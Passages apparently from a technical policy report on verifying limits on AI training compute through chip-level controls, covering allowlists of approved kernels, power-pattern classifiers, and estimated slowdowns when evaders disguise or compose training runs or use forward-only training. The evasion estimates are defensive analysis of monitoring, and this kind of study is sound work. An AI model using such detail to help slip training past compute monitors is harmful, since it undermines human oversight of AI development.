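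Miners were open adversaries of the kind Petrie and Aarne describe. They owned the cards, could replace the software, and could see from the mining speed whether a change had worked. Recognising mining was also easier for NVIDIA than recognising training would be for a treaty inspector, because Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm and training has no standard form. Unlike an allowlist of approved kernels, the limiter let through everything it didn't recognise.

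### What an allowlist adds

An allowlist makes operations easier to count because reviewers can attach a formula to each approved kernel, such as 2mkn operations for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix. The guarantee processor then only has to read the shapes in each launch. For an interpreter kernel, it also has to read the kernel's instruction list.

It also reduces the number of workloads a classifier has to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp had to include recordings of 25 kinds of non-AI workload, from sorting to Fourier transforms. A chip limited to the example list should normally be running a language model, so a power pattern typical of sorting would be a reason to inspect it. Inspectors could train the classifier on the approved models and on training runs built from the approved kernels, but nobody has done this yet.

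Composition and disguise would both slow evaders down. Composed training takes an estimated 1.4 to 14 times as long as direct training, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested took 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If these factors multiply, the combined slowdown is roughly 2 to 46 times, and the 290-day run would take between a year and a half and 36 years. The true range could be narrower, because some of the delays may overlap. Disguises that mix training with other work also leave fewer operations for training under the cap, because the counter includes both.

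Forward-only training is especially hard to recognise because it uses the same launches as inference, but it still has to stay within the cap. At the 180-fold slowdown estimated for training a small language model from scratch, 10²⁶ operations of forward-only training would achieve about as much as 6×10²³ operations of backpropagation.
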